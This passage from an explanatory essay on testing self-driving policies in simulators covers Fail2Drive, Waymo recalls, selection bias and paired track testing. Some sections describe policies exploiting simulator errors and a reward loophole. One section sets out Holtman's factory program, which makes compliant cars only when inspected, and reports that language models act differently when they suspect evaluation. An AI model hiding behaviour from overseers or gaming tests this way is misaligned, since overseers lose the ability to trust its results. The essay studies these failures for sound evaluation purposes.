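The experiment was small, and the simulator's images were not photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the effect of the sensors. Mixed reality also had an advantage because most of each mixed image came from the real camera. Mixed reality was less accurate for distant objects away from the centre of the view. With two obstacles 1.6 metres from the car, the outlines of the virtual and real obstacles shared only 29% of their combined area.

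### Simulators that disagree

The choice of simulator can also change a test's result. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different simulators gave results for the same driver-assistance system that differed from each other and from reality. If a policy passes in one simulator and fails in another in the same scenario, at least one result must be wrong about the road. Matching results don't prove that either is right, because both simulators may leave out the same thing. For example, if neither includes spray from the lorry ahead, a policy may pass in both and still fail on the road.

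Even in a single simulator, the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed anything. Engineers call such a test *flaky*. A test can be flaky when the simulator and the policy run as separate programs and an image occasionally arrives one step late. The delay makes no difference if the policy has a large margin, but it may turn a pass into a failure if the car normally stops 10 centimetres from an obstacle.

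Repeating the test helps find such cases. If a scenario ends in a crash one time in ten, a single run misses the problem 90% of the time, while twenty independent runs all miss it only 12% of the time.

However, a simulator that always gives the same answer isn't necessarily better. The Donkey Car's depth-sensor system failed four of its eight real runs on the same layout, so a simulator that always passed it or always failed it would have misjudged its reliability. A test should include some variation between runs, provided it comes from things that also vary on the road, such as sensor noise. Variation caused by a busy computer is a fault in the simulator, but both kinds look the same in a table of results.

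### When generated images look right

Developers can generate realistic sensor data without a physical car. *Neural rendering* uses recordings of a street to train a model that can draw the street from new positions. The results are likely to be best near the recorded route, because elsewhere the model has to fill in surfaces that no camera captured. Learned world models, such as comma.ai's and Waymo's, can generate scenes that nobody has recorded.

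Researchers usually measure the fidelity of generated data by comparing it with a recording made from the same position. The Donkey Car experiment used twelve measures of image similarity. One of them, *structural similarity*, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of two images, and equals 1 if the images are identical. For scenes with obstacles, the simulated images scored 0.21 and the mixed-reality images 0.93. The researchers also compared the depth data point by point, and found an average error of about 11 centimetres in simulation and 4 in mixed reality.

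A generated image can get a good similarity score and still contain a serious error. Suppose a camera image has two million pixels, and a distant pedestrian covers 1,000 of them. If the generator leaves her out, and each of those pixels changes by 100 brightness levels out of 255, the mean squared error for the whole image is only 5. If the generator includes her but makes every pixel 5 levels brighter, the error is 25, five times as large, even though the pedestrian is still visible.

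Asking people whether the images look real doesn't solve the problem either, because a perception network may rely on details that people ignore. A renderer that smooths away fine texture might make a real-looking cyclist harder for the network to detect. A renderer that leaves unusually sharp edges around the cyclist could make her easier to detect than a real cyclist, so the car might pass a test that it would fail on the road.

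A more relevant check is to run the detection software on matched pairs of real and generated images and compare what it detects and how long each miss lasts. The tester can then compare the policy's decisions. The result applies only to that software, since another network may depend on different details. The tester also cannot run this check for an event that no car has recorded, such as a particular lorry shedding its load at night, because there is no real image to compare.

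According to the Donkey Car study, generated images take longer to compute, do not correct the car's motion, and can still contain artefacts and invented content.

### Hay bales, animals and a picture of a road

Even perfect images don't help if the test never includes the situation that would make the policy fail. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured how much unfamiliar situations affect driving policies in CARLA. Policies often train on the same types of scenario that later appear in their tests, so a high score may partly reflect memorised patterns.

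The benchmark has 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres in length. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting positions and traffic conditions. One has a standard CARLA scenario or no special event, and the other adds an unfamiliar element from one of 17 types of scenario. The difference between the two results measures the effect of the added element.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned policies, running each with three random seeds. On average, the policies succeeded on 63% of the familiar routes and 48% of the changed ones. The benchmark's headline figure, a fall of 22.8%, is an average of relative changes. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formula as 100 × (new score − familiar score)/familiar score. They also extended a rule-based program, which had access to the simulator's internal data, to handle the new scenarios. It succeeded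 on 95% of the changed routes, so the learned policies' low scores were not the result of impossible tests.

The effect on the four strongest policies depended heavily on the type of change. The score in this table combines the success rate with CARLA's driving score.

| Type of change | Examples | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour required | A completely blocked road; pedestrians walking along the lane | −53.6% |
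| Unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | A car parked at an odd angle; a work zone without its warning sign | −33.6% |
| Unfamiliar reason to slow down | An animal instead of a pedestrian; a braking car without brake lights | −7.2% |
| Irrelevant surroundings | A crowd on the pavement; a work zone in the opposite lane | −4.4% |

Perfect detection did not prevent these failures. One of the seven policies, PlanT 2.0, receives exact object positions from the simulator, yet its success rate fell by 31.8%, more than any other policy's. In one work zone, its score dropped from 100 to 0 when the traffic cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained. The policy had apparently learned to steer around a pattern of cones rather than around anything that blocked the lane.

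TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, had the opposite weakness. Its score in a work zone fell from 33 to 0 when the main warning sign was missing. A work zone without the sign would still look realistic to a person, so this result also illustrates why human judgement is a poor check on test images.

In the most extreme scenario, a wall blocked the whole road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road on it. All four policies scored close to 100 without the wall and 0 with it. Even TransFuser++ scored 0, although it uses lidar, and a photograph cannot make a wall look like open space to lidar.

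The size of the fall in the blocked-road tests is hard to interpret, however, because the matching familiar route had no obstacle. The fall therefore reflects both the difficulty of stopping for an obstacle and the difficulty of recognising an unfamiliar one. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal gives a cleaner comparison, because the car has to stop in both cases.

The score also exaggerated one failure. SimLingo, a policy built on a vision-language model, committed stop-sign infractions in 6% of the ordinary scenarios and 33% of those where snow, stickers or other textures covered part of the sign. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, and CARLA deducts points for that. On a real road, stopping too early would be a much smaller fault than driving past the sign without stopping.

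Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary condition for robustness in reality, though they don't claim that their results carry over to real roads. This condition is reasonable for policies trained in CARLA but too strong as a general rule. The Donkey Car's camera system, trained on real images, failed every simulated run at the bend but passed every real one.

### Officers and ambulances

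Some situations that seem exotic in a simulator are common on city streets. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers of driverless cars about a pattern of their cars interfering with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

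One of Waymo's recalls that year concerned how its cars respond to hand signals. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash in May that led to it. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the junction seemed clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car followed the officer's directions before losing sight of him, and that Waymo completed a software update on 6 November.

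The hidden officer has the same effect as a run of missed frames, because in both cases the policy has to retain an instruction after the person who gave it disappears from the sensor data. Even a simulator that models police officers' gestures perfectly could fail to expose a policy that loses the instruction if nothing ever blocks the car's view of an officer.

A test can also end too early to show a failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing. A car would have passed a four-second test that ended while it was still stopped. NHTSA is now investigating whether Waymo's software update fixed the problem, because most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed it.

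Closed lanes have also caused repeated trouble. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo recalled its cars in June because they could enter motorway construction zones at speed, either because they failed to recognise the zones or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none of which involved a collision or injury. Waymo has stopped all motorway trips while it works on a solution. Holtman recommends this kind of safeguard, which keeps the car away from situations it can't yet handle.

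These failures could have happened even if Waymo's simulator included officers, buses and closed lanes. The developers may have simulated the wrong variations, or the score may not have penalised the car's response. An accident rate can also exclude such failures, since a car can block an ambulance without hitting another vehicle.

### What slowing down can make up for

A policy can tolerate some missing content if it slows down when it is uncertain. At 10 metres per second, the car in the lorry example needs 10.1 metres to stop. If the lorry comes into view 45 metres ahead and the software misses it for 20 frames, the car travels 20 metres before it responds and stops with about 15 metres to spare. At 20 metres per second, the same run of missed frames would cause a crash.

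To slow down in time, however, the car needs some sign that its information is unreliable. Fog is one such sign, and so is a solid object that the software detects but cannot identify. If the software wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence, nothing prompts the policy to slow down. The policies in *Fail2Drive* often lacked any such fallback and kept following their lane in unfamiliar situations.

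Slowing down is also not always enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that, on faster roads, might slow but not stop when they detected a possibly impassable flooded lane. Stopping would have been correct in that case, but a car that stops in front of an ambulance causes a different problem. An opinion article in Streetsblog therefore proposes that safety tests cover what driverless cars do when their confidence drops, and when an authorised person can override their normal behaviour.

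A test that includes nothing unfamiliar cannot show whether a policy has a safe fallback. Suppose one policy brakes for anything solid in its lane, while another brakes only for vehicles, people and traffic cones. In a simulator with no other obstacles, the two policies drive identically and get the same score, however many kilometres they cover. Adding one mattress to the road would distinguish them, because only the first policy would brake for it.

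A policy that passes the mattress test will probably stop for a hay bale too, since the same rule covers both. But that rule doesn't cover a police officer standing beside the road with a raised hand, because the lane in front of the car is empty.

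## Policies fitted to the simulator and policies that recognise a test

Developers often train a policy in a simulator, keep the version that scores best there and treat its score as evidence that it is ready for the road. The same score would be stronger evidence if the policy had been developed without that simulator, because training and selection both favour policies that exploit the simulator's errors.

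Suppose a simulator overstates the grip on one bend. If engineers who have never used it write a policy that takes the bend at an ordinary speed, the error doesn't affect the test result. But a policy trained in the simulator tries higher speeds, earns more points for progress and never slides off, so it learns to take the bend too fast for the real road. The simulator is adequate for testing the first policy but not the second.

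### The best of a thousand

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate policies that would each succeed in 80% of scenarios on the road. Their simulated scores differ from 80% by independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the scores lie between 78% and 82%. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best simulated score is about 86.5%, which is 6.5 points too high.

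With ten candidates the overstatement would be 3.1 points, and with a million it would be 9.7. Running more scenarios doesn't reduce the overstatement if the errors come from the simulator itself, because the winning candidate benefits from the same errors again.

Selection adds less when the candidates share some of the error. If a grip setting that is wrong for every candidate accounts for three-quarters of the error variance, each candidate's own error has a standard deviation of 1 point, and selection adds 3.2 points instead of 6.5. If the candidates share all of the error, selection adds nothing. The shared error can still mislead a developer who wants to certify the winner.

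Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points as well, the best simulated score is about 9.2 points above the average, and on average half of that lead is real. Choosing the top scorer in a flawed simulator can therefore find a better-than-average policy, but its score tends to overstate its true success rate.

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this overestimate the *simulation optimisation bias*. The top simulated score is always at least as high as the simulated score of the policy that is best in reality. If the simulator's errors average zero, that policy's simulated score matches its real score on average, so the top simulated score is, on average, at least as high as any candidate's real score.

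### What policies have exploited

Driving policies have exploited errors in simulated images, physics and traffic. In comma.ai's older simulator, a policy could use distortion in the redrawn video to work out which way to steer back to the recorded path. Real camera images contain no such clue. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* describes this as cheating. comma.ai responded by limiting the image-processing part of the network to passing on roughly 700 bits of information, which leaves less room for details of faint image faults.

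A policy that the company trained only on recordings had the smallest average path error on 1,500 held-out recordings, at 0.361, compared with 0.369 and 0.394 for policies trained in its two simulators. But it failed the closed-loop tests in MetaDrive, a separate simulator, so a developer who relied on the held-out recordings would have chosen the wrong policy.

In the Tartu project, Sisask and colleagues found that their early policies took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage. They then limited friction so that a car entering a bend too fast ran wide, giving each car a coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 that the policy couldn't observe. They also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress there.

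Testing in CARLA also exposed a fault in the training reward. The reward penalised crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove round it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. They attribute the rest to a difference in rules, because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. Someone had to watch the recordings to separate the real fault from these false alarms.

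Policies can also become fitted to the traffic they train in. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play and then tested them with different drivers. A policy caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among cars using the intelligent driver model. That higher rate did not improve steadily over 100 billion steps of training experience.

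The overall benchmark score is weaker evidence of overfitting than the collision rates. In 1,000 busy scenes, the self-play policy's score fell from 59.5 among its own copies to 46.7 among the formula-driven cars. But a rule-based planner, which had not practised with either kind of traffic, also fell, from 29.1 to 24.0, so some of the self-play policy's fall may have come from harder traffic.

### Crashes missing from a world model

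A policy can also exploit an error in learned world models. Developers train these models mostly on recordings of ordinary driving, in which dangerous moments almost always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a test of two such models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a crash. Each model received an image from half a second before the collision and the path the car took. Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%.

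In the other scenes, the generated car often left its intended path, or the vehicle ahead moved at the same speed, so the gap never closed. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished. *StressDream* (2026) reports the same problem in a different driving model that had not been trained on collisions.

The dashcam test also included a third model, trained on a mixture of routine driving and accident videos. It generated the collision in 86% of the scenes. In 50 uneventful clips from the same accident dataset, it generated a false collision 8% of the time, compared with 2% for the other two models.

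The researchers then used the models' predictions to choose between braking and continuing as a van approached a pedestrian dummy, although a person drove the van throughout. After the dummy started to cross, the choice was to brake at only 30% of the decision points using Vista's predictions, and at all of them using the corrected model's.

Suppose a risky overtake earns 2 points for progress but causes a crash 5% of the time, which loses 100 points. Its true value is −3 points on average. If the world model generates only 9% of those crashes, overtaking appears to be worth about +1.6 points, and a policy trained in the model will learn to overtake. If the model generates 86% of them, overtaking appears to be worth −2.3 points, and the policy will learn to wait.

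The dashcam test shows an error that a policy could exploit, but no policy was trained in those models to check whether it would. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, warns more generally that actions that look best in a learned model can fail in the real environment. The risk is greatest when the same model is used for both training and testing. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a world model that supports both training and evaluation of driving policies. Its evidence from the road is that internal testers noticed qualitative improvements.

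### How far the checks help

In the example with 1,000 candidates, testing the winner in a second simulator with unrelated errors would remove the overstatement. The winner would score 80% there on average, because it was not selected for that simulator's errors. But if the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score in the second is still 3.2 points too high on average. If the developer starts choosing candidates by their average score in both simulators, the overstatement is 4.6 points even when the errors are unrelated, and an unbiased check requires a third test.

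Held-out scenarios show whether a policy has memorised its training routes. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) removed the test town from a CARLA policy's training data, and its score there fell from 28.6 to 13.4. The town had supplied almost 40% of the original data, so the fall may partly reflect less varied training. Even a good score in a new town wouldn't rule out exploitation of the simulator, because a policy that relies on the simulator giving tyres too much grip will find the same grip in every town.

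Changing the other drivers has a similar limit, because all the cars still share the simulator's physics. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes two such checks on self-play policies. One puts the policy among replayed human drivers, and the other puts it among policies from separate training runs, which may have developed different habits. The gains from training persisted in both, which is evidence against a private convention like the one in Tartu, where the wrong car gave way.

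An *ensemble* is a group of models trained to make the same prediction. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) uses one to train automated cars for traffic control. The method lowers the reward when the models' predictions differ and ends the simulated drive when they differ too much. This discourages a policy from entering situations that the training data hardly cover. But if every model in the ensemble learned from crash-free recordings, they may all predict that the other car will vanish, and the policy then gets no penalty.

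Real results can expose errors that all the simulators share. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes a method that trains robot policies in randomly varied simulations, runs them on the real robot and uses their scores to adjust the variation. The researchers used 700 real runs to compare the method with others. A car developer can't collect crashes in the same way, so this approach is better suited to correcting steering or comfort than to finding rare collisions.

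### Parked cars that give the scenario away

A policy can also learn to recognise a particular test. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the tested car. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that their policy predicted slower driving before the parked car had moved. CARLA uses a distinctive arrangement of parked cars for this scenario, so the policy could predict from the arrangement alone that a car would pull out.

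In this case, recognising the scenario caused a crash. CARLA times the parked car's departure by the tested car's speed, so braking early delays the departure. The policy's training had included no late departures. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the tested car to within 6 metres of the parked one, the policy planned to drive on at 36 km/h. If the timing had matched its training, the policy would have passed, and the tester might have concluded that it had detected the hazard when it had only memorised it.

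### Volkswagen's laboratory test

The policy in CARLA recognised a scenario but had no separate way of driving for tests. By contrast, people had built separate test settings into Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 of these cars from the model years 2009 to 2015.

In a laboratory emissions test, the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds, and nobody needs to steer. According to the EPA, Volkswagen's software checked the steering wheel position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. Otherwise it weakened them, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

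Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same low reading every time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the high emissions in 2014 by driving cars on public roads with portable measuring equipment.

A driving policy that behaved like this would break one of the conditions for an omission from the simulator to be harmless, which is that the policy chooses its action only from what the simulator includes. A large margin in the test would not protect against this, because the policy might keep 30 metres from the car in front in simulation and 5 metres on the road.

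### A factory that makes electric cars for the inspector

Volkswagen's software followed its developers' instructions. Holtman showed in 2019 that hiding from a test can also be the best strategy for a program that pursues a goal its developers don't want. He was commenting on *Deceptive Alignment*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong about a program that acts as though it shares its developers' goal because it expects them to modify it if it doesn't.

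Holtman wrote such a program by hand, using the simulator from his *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). The program runs a car factory for 25 steps and makes one car at each step. A petrol car is worth 1 under its original goal and an electric car is worth 0, but its overseer prefers electric cars. The overseer inspects every *n*th car and, if that car runs on petrol, reprograms the factory to prefer electric cars from then on. The program has all this information and calculates the best plan under its original goal, with later cars counting for less.

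In the plans below, *p* is a petrol car and *e* an electric one, and capitals mark the inspected cars.

| Inspection | Cars made, in order | Petrol cars |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10th car | pppppppppEpppppppppEppppp | 23 |
| Every 5th car | ppppEppppEppppEppppEppppP | 21 |
| Every 4th car | pppEpppEpppEpppEpppEpppPe | 19 |
| Every 2nd car | pEpEpEpEpEpEpEpEpEpEpEpPe | 13 |
| Every car | PEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEE | 1 |

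An overseer who inspects every tenth car sees two electric cars and no petrol cars, although 23 of the 25 run on petrol.

The program stops hiding when it has too little left to gain. A discount of 0.9 per step closely reproduces Holtman's scores. Suppose the overseer is about to inspect car 24. A petrol car now is worth 1, but the program will then have to make an electric car at step 25. An electric car now is worth nothing but lets the program make a petrol car at step 25, which is worth only 0.9. So the program makes the petrol car now and accepts the reprogramming. If two uninspected steps followed the inspection, hiding would be worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and the program would still hide. When the overseer inspects the 25th and last car, hiding gains nothing.

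If the overseer inspects every car, the program can make only one petrol car before the overseer reprograms it. Later cars count for less, so it makes that car immediately.

*Deceptive alignment* lists one condition for this behaviour as the program expecting the threat of modification to go away eventually. Holtman's example shows that gaps between inspections are enough, but the program must also be able to tell when they occur. If the overseer instead inspected each car with 10% probability and no warning, the program's best plan would be to make petrol cars from the start, and the overseer would catch it within 25 cars about 93% of the time.

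Holtman chose the program's goal and told it how the inspections worked. His example shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often training would produce it.

### Have AI models or cars learned to notice tests?

Large language models sometimes recognise tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI reported that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation. In their experiments, models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they believed they were being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that Apollo saw so many such remarks in preliminary tests that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

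None of the driving studies described here found a policy that could tell a test from ordinary driving and drove more safely in the test. The nearest case is the policy that recognised CARLA's parked cars, and it gained nothing by doing so. But none of these studies was designed to find one, so they are weak evidence that none exists.

A driving policy could behave this way without having a goal of its own. Suppose developers train it on real recordings and generated video, but penalise it for following other vehicles too closely only in the generated video. The policy could then learn to keep its distance only when the images look generated. A tester could check for this by adding the generator's typical image faults to real recordings and seeing whether the policy's planned following distance changes.

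## Checking the simulator against the road and estimating a crash rate

Testing only on real roads would avoid every doubt about simulated tyres, traffic and sensors, but it would require enormous distances. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

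American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If the probability of a death in any one mile is *F*, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. The cars have demonstrated a rate no higher than the human one, with 95% confidence, once a fleet at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death. For a small *F*, this takes

*n* = ln 20/*F* = 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles,

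or about 440 million km. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. One death on the way would raise the requirement to 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At the reported human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires only 3.9 million injury-free miles.

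### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo says its fleet, the largest driverless fleet in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. In December, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the figure may include supervised driving.

Waymo's total is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. If nobody had died, that distance would support the claim about deaths with 94.8% confidence. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. One death lowers the confidence to 79%, and a second would lower it to 57%. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports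 another death, in Dallas in August, after the period the total covers.

The motorcyclist's death is hardly evidence that the Waymo car drove badly. But the national rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so leaving this one out would bias the comparison. Including it can make Waymo look worse, because the two rates count crashes differently. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100. The national death rate uses the first method, while counting every death in a crash involving a Waymo car, per Waymo mile, uses the second. The comparison also depends on where the cars drive, since Waymo's own human benchmark for crashes with serious injuries is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

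Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. It does have enough to analyse injury crashes. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes over 271 million miles. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of 58.

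Waymo produced these figures itself and adjusted the human injury rate upward to account for crashes that nobody reported to the police. The independent study by Teoh and colleagues also found far fewer crashes overall, though Clubic notes that the cars' crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'.

These miles are good evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people on the streets where they have driven. They are weaker evidence about deaths, about next month's software, or about a snowy city, since none of the cities in the data gets much snow. They also couldn't inform the decision to let the cars drive, because they were driven after it. For those questions, a developer needs simulation and a way to check how often its results are right.

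### Running the same test twice

In *paired testing*, a developer runs the same scenario in the simulator and on a track or road. Each pair is an agreed pass, an agreed failure, a false pass or a false failure. The overall rate of agreement can mislead. If a policy fails 1% of its real runs, a simulator that always reported a pass would agree with 99% of them and miss every failure. The developer learns more from the share of simulated passes that fail in the real run and the share of simulated failures that pass.

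*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test with a full-sized Lincoln controlled by Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving software. The researchers built a digital copy of a California test site from laser scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road, then walks on. They varied the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

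About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The unsafe cases had no simple relation to the three settings, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed them. Fremont and colleagues tested seven of the cases on the track, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road. About eight people spent half a day setting up the scenario and another half day doing around 25 runs.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
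|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Safe, but with similar cases that were unsafe | 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Safe, with similar cases that were also safe | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second.

The simulator was useful for finding dangerous tests. Five of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, compared with one of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation. But the same results are a poor basis for estimating how often the car would fail. The car failed 2% of all cases in simulation, and five-eighths of that is 1.25%. It passed the other 98%, and one-fifteenth of that is 6.5%. The estimated real failure rate is the sum, 7.8%, which is almost four times the simulated rate, and most of it comes from cases that the car passed in simulation.

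That estimate is probably too high, because ten of the 15 runs tested cases chosen for being close to failures. It also depends heavily on one run. Even if all 15 runs were independent, one failure would be compatible with a false-pass rate between 0.2% and 32%. When nearly every simulated run passes, a small error in the false-pass rate can matter more than everything the developer learns from the simulated failures.

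### When the track disagrees with itself

The same scenario can be safe on one run and unsafe on the next. One scenario that the car failed in simulation was unsafe in two of its four track runs, and in one that it passed in simulation, the closest distance varied from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Some of the variation may have come from the crew, who started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. But if a car really fails a scenario half the time, two real runs will have different outcomes half the time, so even a perfect simulator could not match every run. In that case, the tester has to repeat the scenario in simulation and on the track and compare how often the car fails in each.

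The verdicts also depend on the limit the tester chooses. In one track run of a supposedly very safe case, the car came within 2.79 metres of the dummy. With a limit of 3 metres instead of 2.5, that run would have been a second false pass.

The one actual false pass had a large margin in simulation. The simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, the second-largest distance among the seven cases, but the real car came within 1.94 metres on the track. Fremont and colleagues attribute the failure to Apollo's planning, which often switched between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. A margin protects against errors with gradual effects, such as slightly weaker brakes, but much less against a small difference that changes the policy's decision.

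Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four recorded track runs five times, using the dummy's actual timing, to separate errors in staging the test from errors in the simulator. They compared the car's paths using the *Skorokhod distance*, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in both position and timing. If two paths differ by one metre at a single point, or one is a second late throughout, the distance is 1.

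The simulated paths differed from the real ones by about 5 to 11 on this scale, and from one another by about 1 to 4. If a developer could prove an upper limit on the mismatch, a large enough safety distance in simulation would guarantee a safe distance on the road. But a limit of 5 metres would help little on these streets, which are about 6 metres wide.

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two newer studies that paired other parts of the test. One compared a small physical car with its digital copy, and the other compared real and simulated lidar while keeping the scene and its movements the same. They warn that results from a small car do not establish what a full-sized one will do. The Donkey Car experiment shows why a developer needs to run paired tests of the complete system, since the same simulator produced false failures at a bend and false passes in another room.

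### A million simulated runs and 200 real ones

Paired tests can also correct a simulated failure rate. Suppose a policy fails 1.0% of a million simulated scenarios, drawn at random from the situations it will meet. The developer draws another 200 in the same way and runs each both in simulation and on a track. The policy fails 4 on the track and 3 in simulation, including 2 that it fails in both.

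In the paired runs, the simulated failure rate was 1.5% and the real one 2.0%, so the simulator was half a percentage point too low. Adding that difference to the result of the million runs gives

corrected rate = 1.0% + (2.0% − 1.5%) = 1.5%.

The *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance, depends mainly on how often the paired verdicts disagree. Here they disagree three times, in two false passes and one false failure. The standard error of the correction is

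√((3/200 − 0.005²)/200) = 0.0087,

or about 0.9 percentage points. The million simulated runs add only 0.01 points of their own. Without the simulator, the 200 track runs would have given an estimate of 2.0% with a standard error of 1.0.

The million simulated runs therefore improved the estimate about as much as 62 more track runs would have. Another ten million would barely improve it further, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs.

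The improvement depends on whether the policy fails the same scenarios on the track and in simulation. Throughout this table, it fails 4 track runs and 3 simulated ones, so the corrected rate stays at 1.5%, but the number of shared failures changes.

| Failures in common | False passes | False failures | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
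| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |

With one shared failure or none, the corrected estimate is less precise than an estimate from the track runs alone. In general, the correction helps only if shared failures outnumber false failures. A simulator with almost the right failure rate can still be useless for this correction if the policy fails in different scenarios in simulation than on the track.

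A developer can reduce the damage by applying only part of the correction, a technique that statisticians call a *control variate*. The estimate is then

2.0% + *k*(1.0% − 1.5%),

where *k* is larger when simulated and real failures coincide more often. With two failures in common, the best *k* is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 1.7% and a standard error of 0.8. With none in common, the best *k* is close to zero, so the developer ends up relying on the track. But *k* also has to come from the paired runs, and a handful of failures cannot determine it precisely.

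Real crashes are much rarer than the failures in this example. The driver in the discussion of the simulation lemma crashes about once in 120,000 minutes. Showing with 95% confidence that false passes are no more common than those crashes would take about 360,000 one-minute pairs with no false passes. At 25 track runs per half day, the crew would need almost 20 years to collect that many pairs.

### Making rare events common

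A developer can save most of that time with *importance sampling*, which means testing dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and then correcting for the change. If a situation has probability *p* on the road and the developer simulates it with probability *q*, the developer multiplies each result from that situation by *p*/*q*.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the policy crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. It therefore crashes once in a million encounters. In ordinary random testing, the developer would need about 100 million simulated encounters to see 100 crashes.

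Now suppose the car ahead brakes hard in half of the simulated encounters. In 20,000 runs, it does so 10,000 times, and the policy crashes about 100 times. Each of those crashes has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is

100 × 0.0002/20,000 = 1 in a million,

which is correct, from a 5,000th of the runs.

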